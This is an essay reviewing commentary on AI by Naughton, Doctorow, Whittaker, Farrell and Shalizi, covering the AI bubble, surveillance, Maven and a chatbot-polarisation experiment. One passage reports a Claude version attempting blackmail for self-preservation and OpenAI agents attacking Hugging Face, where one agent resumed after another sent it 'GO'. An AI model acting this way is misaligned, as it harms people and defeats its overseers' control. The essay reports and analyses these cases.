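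Naughton agreed that a crash was coming. On 17 November 2025 he reminded readers that he expected it in 2026, adding that he wasn't an economist and didn't invest in shares. He then turned to Bill Janeway, an economist and former venture capitalist from whose book he had learned how much speculative bubbles have contributed to technology. Janeway argues that investors can't know in advance what a railway or an electricity grid will earn, so it often takes a mania to get one built. The builders go bust, but what they built remains, and later companies find profitable uses for it. Naughton found it "oddly reassuring" that Janeway didn't know how well AI would fit this pattern.

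Doctorow had raised much the same question in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), where he separated tech bubbles that leave something behind from those that don't. In *The AI that we'll have after AI* (October 2025), he answered that he expected the AI bubble to leave behind cheap chips, skilled people looking for work, and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He sends his own blog posts over fibre-optic cable that the fraudulent telecoms company Worldcom left in the ground. He was delighted by a voice assistant for dishwashers that runs offline on a chip costing a few dollars.

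The cheap chips are the weakest item on the list. Doctorow says that AI chips last two or three years. If so, a bankrupt company's chips would soon be worthless, unlike cable or railway track. The models and the skills should last longer.

Doctorow and Janeway agree that this bubble could leave something useful, but they differ over whether that makes up for the damage. Janeway calls such bubbles productive, while Doctorow says bubbles are always bad and that he would rather have got his fibre without a fraud. Naughton hasn't clearly chosen between them. Three days before he recommended Janeway, he recommended an essay by Derek Thompson that also compared AI to the American railways but quoted a historian on the bankruptcies and two depressions the railways left behind.

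### The falls of autumn 2026

The market turned within the year Naughton had named. On 5 November 2026, two days after the American midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10 per cent from a peak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked the falls to voters' support for limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public in a record-breaking offering. According to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), the Nasdaq fell 5.28 per cent the next day and lost the last of its gains for the year.

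Doctorow had predicted that investors would eventually ask for their money back. The worries about financing and returns fit that prediction, as does the trouble at Nvidia. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, thought the bubble had finally popped, partly because Nvidia was unlikely to go on acting as the industry's bank. The voters' revolt is different because it threatens the supply of data centres, which a company can run short of whether its customers want more AI or less.

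The economy had not collapsed either. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, called the AI boom a bubble but admitted he was less sure than he had been about American housing twenty years earlier. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, wrote that AI shares might partly recover and treated a recession as a possibility. Like Doctorow, he thought the sooner the bubble burst the better. The index's fall back to where it started the year has hurt many investors, but it is far from the "economy of ashes and rubble" that Doctorow imagined for the student at Cornell. The falls also can't settle whether AI can do people's jobs, since a technology can outlast many of the companies built on it, as the web did when internet companies failed after 2000.

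### Whittaker on surveillance

Whittaker thinks today's AI companies owe their position to the advertising business. In her essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she traced the present boom to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Its basic techniques were decades old, but the supply of labelled data from the web and of powerful chips had grown. Companies such as Google and Facebook had the most of both, because they had spent years collecting information about people to sell advertising. University researchers came to depend on these companies for computing power and funding, which made them less free to criticise.

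The Chinese model DeepSeek complicates this argument because, by Doctorow's account, it needs only a fraction of the resources that American companies use. He puts much of his hope in such open models, but Whittaker is less hopeful. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), she, David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West argued that people who build on open models still rely on the largest companies for computing power and development tools. A model running on Doctorow's laptop doesn't need those companies' computing power, though someone had to pay to train it.

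She also thinks that using AI on people is surveillance, whatever data went into it. At a TechCrunch conference in 2023 she gave the example of a camera that guesses from your face whether you are happy or lying. The guess may be nonsense, but it becomes a new record about you, and an employer or a border guard may act on it. Better privacy rules for the original data wouldn't solve this, because the system produces information about you, true or false, that you never gave to anyone.

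Whittaker's warning about agents is more practical. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she imagined asking an agent to find a concert, buy the tickets and tell your friends. To message them, the agent would need access to your messaging app. Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone and decrypts it only on the recipient's, so even Signal can't read it. An agent would read the message once it is decrypted and would probably send it to a company's servers for processing, so the conversation would no longer be private even though the encryption still worked.

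The best reply is that the agent could run on the user's own device. Then no company would see the messages, and phones can already run small models. For larger tasks, Apple has designed servers that are supposed to keep no data and let outside researchers check the software. This would deal with much of Whittaker's objection, but data kept on the device could still be stolen. Microsoft's Recall, for example, takes regular screenshots of a Windows computer, makes them searchable and stores them on the machine itself. Signal blocked it from capturing chats in May 2025 because anyone who broke into the computer could find everything in one place. Signal had to use a setting meant for protecting copyrighted films, as Microsoft hadn't given app makers a proper way to refuse.

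If your friend installs an agent, it also reads what you wrote to them, without your permission. An agent that could open only the apps its owner had chosen, and that let apps like Signal block it, would meet most of these objections. But it would be less useful, so companies have a reason not to build it that way.

Naughton came closest to Whittaker's subject on 10 April 2026, though he didn't name her, when he recommended the essay by Margaret Heffernan, who wouldn't let an agent email her friends or arrange lunch with her daughter. But Heffernan objected that this would be crass and impersonal. Naughton's usual concern, the power of a few companies over everybody else, is closer to Whittaker's.

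### Maven and the school in Minab

Whittaker and Naughton also share an interest in Maven, the American military's system for finding targets. In 2018 Google had a contract to build AI for it, and Whittaker, who still worked there, helped organise a protest by employees. More than 4,000 of them signed a letter of objection, some engineers resigned, and Google gave up the contract. Palantir, a data company that works for the military, took over and spent six years building Maven into a system that combines satellite images, intercepted signals and sensor readings, and follows a target from first detection to the order to strike.

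Kevin T. Baker's *Guardian* essay on the Iranian school, which Naughton recommended on 8 April 2026, was about this system. The school was in Minab, in southern Iran, and the bombing on 28 February killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Satellite images showed that the building had been separate from the neighbouring base since 2016 at the latest, so the database was about ten years out of date. Baker also blamed the people who had built a system fast enough to make such a mistake deadly.

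Baker called the obsession with Claude's part in the bombing a kind of "AI psychosis" that afflicts the technology's critics as severely as its boosters. Naughton called Baker's article a "great piece" and added that AI psychosis was spreading, so he accepted a criticism that could apply to some of the writers he admires. His own complaint that corporations escape blame covers only part of Baker's argument, because the database belonged to a government agency and Palantir didn't decide to bomb Minab.

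Baker's criticism doesn't really apply to Whittaker, who had objected to Maven eight years earlier, when it was still a Google contract. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West complained that debate about AI and weapons focused on whether a model might one day help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, while armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and choosing targets.

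## Henry Farrell on AI as a social technology

Farrell agrees with Bender that people are wrong to imagine a mind inside a language model, but he takes the technology more seriously than she does. He and his co-authors compare it to markets, bureaucracies and print, which transformed societies without having minds. The literary scholar Ted Underwood calls this "a somewhat more positive response" than dismissing the models as parrots. Naughton likes the comparison, though he draws conclusions from it that Farrell doesn't.

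### What a price leaves out

Farrell set out the argument in *Science* in March 2025 with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, the sociologist James Evans and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn. People have always relied on what others know. Writing, print and internet search give them access to it, and the four authors call these cultural technologies. Markets, bureaucracies and elections are social technologies, which condense what millions of people know or want into something simple enough to act on, such as a price, an official category or an election result.

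Farrell and his colleagues think large models combine the two. A model condenses an enormous body of writing, which users can then rework, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. We picture a single assistant because we find it easier to think about large systems as characters, and Farrell and his colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

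Their comparison with prices comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose a builder can buy a tonne of steel for £500 from a mill that burns coal, or for £540 from one that runs on hydroelectric power. The builder needn't know anything about ore, wages or shipping, because the two prices already include those costs. But the coal mill releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of steel, and nobody pays for the damage. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does £50 of harm, the total cost of that steel is £600. A builder who chooses the lower price therefore buys the steel with the higher total cost, and couldn't discover the mistake by looking at the prices more carefully.

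A carbon tax of £50 a tonne would correct this, but only a government can impose one. Officials also have to choose the £50, which reduces floods and failed harvests all over the world to another single number. So one social technology can correct another, but the correction will also leave things out.

It's harder to say what a language model leaves out. Farrell and colleagues expect it to be most accurate about things that are common in its training text and least accurate about things that are rare or new. They point out that people had to work hard to establish the editors, peer reviewers and libel laws that eventually made print less harmful. They also expect a struggle over money, because writers want to be paid for their text and the owners of models want it cheaply. A few companies own the largest models, so they may be able to keep most of the gains.

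### Grain and government

In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi applied the argument to government, and paid more attention to who wins and loses when somebody decides what to leave out. In their example from nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators where it was stored could then mix poor grain with just enough good grain to sell the lot at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but the system looked so technical that they had trouble explaining how.

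Farrell and Shalizi think people will have even more trouble explaining what AI has done to them, because nobody knows exactly what a model discards. They also expect officials to manipulate it. In China, junior officials already doctor the statistics their superiors use to judge them. If the superiors start relying on reports from a language model, the juniors can doctor the documents fed into it. In a public consultation, a model can sort thousands of comments into themes but may miss the one that raises a problem nobody had thought of, which may be the most useful.

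They see good uses for AI in government, such as translating between the jargons of different armed services, but they object to the idea that it can replace officials. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project for cutting the American government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person answered that AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would have to go anyway.

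Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials constantly have to weigh aims that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed immediately and reviving the economy, and that a cleverer machine doesn't supply one. This seems right, but officials don't have such a measure either, and a government might still prefer a machine's judgement because it costs less.

### Agents and epics

In 2025 Farrell and his co-authors wrote that language models, like library card catalogues, were not intelligent agents. But by the autumn of 2026 AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers and solving famous mathematical problems. It seems odd to call a system that can pursue a goal for hours without help a store of other people's knowledge.

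People who expect AI to escape human control make this point most forcefully. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell described *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Marcus's old opponent Scott Alexander. In the scenario, companies use AI to speed up AI research until the systems surpass people and follow their own aims.

Shalizi and Farrell (2026) published *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* in *The Economist* on 28 October 2026 and republished it in November. They admit that the agents' successes have unsettled people who regard models as "stochastic parrots". They think both those people and the enthusiasts who await a machine god are mistaken, and compare AI to the Homeric epics instead.

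The comparison draws on two old books. Jacques Barzun distinguished intelligence, which is alive and belongs to a person, from intellect, which is knowledge that people have stored and can hand down. Albert Lord described the illiterate singers he and Milman Parry had recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s, who could perform an epic for hours or even days. The singers made a new version each time from stock characters, phrases and situations they had learned, instead of memorising thousands of lines. Farrell and Shalizi think a language model does something similar with everything people have written down, including mathematics and computer code.

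To make an agent, engineers connect the model to a "harness". Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, explains that a harness is an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. If the model writes a proof, the harness can check it in Lean and add the result to the text the model is continuing. When an agent is hacking, the harness adds the responses of the computer under attack. The mathematician Nestor Guillen has similarly described the OpenAI agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, as wrappers around an older "cultural technology" of accumulated mathematics.

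This explains some strange behaviour rather well. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them apparently stopped when it recognised what it was part of, then rejoined after another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell think the message moved it onto a different storyline.

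But people get their goals from stories too. Shalizi and Farrell mention that Alexander the Great took Achilles as his model, and nobody concludes from this that Alexander was only a collection of stories. Agents also use information from outside the library. For example, when Lean checks a new proof, it produces a result that no one had written down before.

The 2025 article listed things that people could do and large models could not, such as acting on a changing world, revising their picture of it as evidence came in, and devising new goals. AI agents now act on a changing world, and within a task they do something like revising their picture of it. Farrell and his co-authors had always allowed that a machine might one day do everything on the list, so he hasn't contradicted himself. Still, his account now explains where these systems' ideas come from much better than it shows that they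 aren't agents.

### Corporations as superintelligent machines

Naughton took up Farrell's idea in the Memex (2025) edition of 26 November, while recommending an essay in which Andrew Brown calls the Vatican the oldest computer in the world. Brown argued that any bureaucracy takes in information, processes it by fixed rules and acts on the result. Naughton said he had thought for years of large corporations as "superintelligent machines". He found much of the speculation about what it would be like to live under such machines "fatuous", because we already know that "it's like living in contemporary liberal democracies!"

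Naughton grouped Farrell with the novelist Charlie Stross, who calls corporations "Slow AIs", and David Runciman, who wrote a book about how we gave control of our lives to corporations, states and AIs. He added that these were all metaphors, with the usual upsides and downsides.

The metaphor is apt in several ways. A large corporation handles more information than any of its employees could follow. It outlives its founders, and it can keep pursuing profit in ways that many people inside it dislike. In 2010, Shalizi similarly described markets and bureaucracies as vast inhuman systems with a "drive" to expand. He joked that the Singularity, the moment when machines are supposed to change human life beyond recognition, had already happened in the industrial revolution.

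But Shalizi also wrote that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Farrell and colleagues warn against treating markets and states as characters, for the same reason that they warn against treating chatbots that way. Naughton uses their comparison but calls corporations superintelligent, which attributes a mind to them.

His inference has more serious problems. The first is that companies are, in Stross's word, "slow". A company can act only as fast as its people can meet and decide, which gives regulators and journalists some chance of catching up, while an AI agent can try thousands of attacks overnight. A company also has to hire and train people before it can open a second office, but anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a model, all with the same faults.

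The people in corporations can also leak documents, go on strike or resign. Google gave up its Maven contract after employees protested. The agent that stopped during the attack on Hugging Face is a discouraging comparison, since it resumed after a brief message. A corporation also needs workers and customers, whereas the machines in the bad ending of *AI 2027* can do without human beings altogether.

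None of this means such machines are coming. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists Naughton once disagreed with about copyright, expect AI to spread slowly because organisations take a long time to adapt to a new technology. Naughton made much the same argument in his column about tractors. It's a better reason for staying calm than our experience of living with corporations, which tells us little about machines that lack the things that help us restrain corporations.

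Farrell is also less confident than Naughton that we know what to expect from AI. He thinks its effects may be as large as those of markets or bureaucracies, but that social scientists aren't yet ready to say what those effects will be.

### Is it a metaphor?

Naughton returned to the idea in "Ten metaphors for AI", his *Observer* piece of 5 April 2026, which listed "cultural technology" first. He credited the metaphor to Gopnik and explained that it presents AI as a tool for accessing knowledge, like printing or libraries, rather than as an artificial mind. He called it "the most realistic framing of the technology".

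Brigitte Nerlich, who writes about metaphors for AI, was reading the piece when a visitor told her that "cultural technology" wasn't a metaphor. She agreed in Making Science Public's *Is ‘cultural technology’ a metaphor for AI?*. Calling language a technology stretches the word, she argued, because nobody built language. Fire is an in-between case, a natural thing that people learned to control. But AI is literally both cultural and a technology, so she preferred Naughton's other word, "framing".

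Shalizi (2025) defines the term more exactly. All technologies are cultural in the sense that people pass them on, but a specifically cultural technology changes how people pass things on, as writing and sound recording did. Language models meet this definition, while fire does not. The distinction matters if the term is meant literally, because it then has to be true and not just illuminating. It probably is true of language models. But a cultural technology, as Shalizi defines it, could also be an agent, so Farrell and his colleagues need a separate argument that language models are not agents.

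Nerlich added that language belongs to everybody who speaks it, whereas companies design and own AI. The framing therefore leads to questions that fit Naughton's own interests, about who shapes these systems and whose values they contain.

### The centrist column

A week later Naughton published a column headlined "In polarised times, AI may be the centrist the world needs". He wrote in Memex (2026) that he expected it to get him "into trouble with everyone", especially critics of AI in its present form, but that "columnists are paid to have opinions". He expected trouble because of what Farrell calls "the AI Fight Club", by which he evidently meant the quarrel between AI's enthusiasts and its critics.

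The column began with familiar Naughton themes. He argued that democracies had become polarised mainly because they had failed for decades to share their prosperity, and that social media then gave the people left behind a voice, which the tabloids amplified. His interest in an experiment by John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, was new. The experiment suggested that chatbots might reduce polarisation.

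According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the experiment appeared on 28 March and used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch wrote that he had already used tens of thousands of the survey's responses to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. He then used the same responses to test how chatbots influence political conversations.

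Burn-Murdoch found that OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all nudged people towards the centre-left by similar amounts, while Elon Musk's Grok nudged them towards the centre-right. GPT would move most people slightly left, but it would move somebody on the far left towards the centre. He reported that hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre, on average, when the chatbots knew their politics and could have flattered them. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

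However, the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch described in UnHerd (2026) how Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users in these conversations and gave half of them opinions from the survey. After each conversation, Burn-Murdoch calculated the user's new opinion by weighting the original one at 80 per cent and the chatbot's answer at 20 per cent.

On a scale from 0 for the far left to 10 for the far right, a user at 10 who talked to a chatbot at 6 would therefore end up at 9.2. The formula moves anyone more extreme than the chatbot a fifth of the way towards it, so they have to become more moderate. The experiment could measure where the chatbots stood, but how far they would move people was an assumption.

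Burn-Murdoch had justified the weighting with a study of AI persuasion. Rosen-Birch objected that its researchers had told the chatbots to persuade people, which isn't what chatbots normally do, and that their results didn't support a shift of 20 per cent for everybody. MediaCat UK's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* mentions a more encouraging 2024 study, in which using AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories, but also warns that chatbot companies have the same incentive as social media companies to keep people hooked.

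*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objected on political grounds. It argued that the survey data exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, so that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. It also argued that nudging everyone towards the centre would push out unusual opinions, some of which may turn out to be right.

In 2025, Farrell and colleagues similarly worried that models, which do best with whatever is most common, might bring about the deadening sameness that the sociologist Max Weber feared from bureaucracy. They contrasted Weber with John Stuart Mill, who hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of life and make them less inclined to fight. Naughton's column was closer to Mill's view, although Burn-Murdoch's simulated users can't show that a chatbot has made any real voter more moderate.
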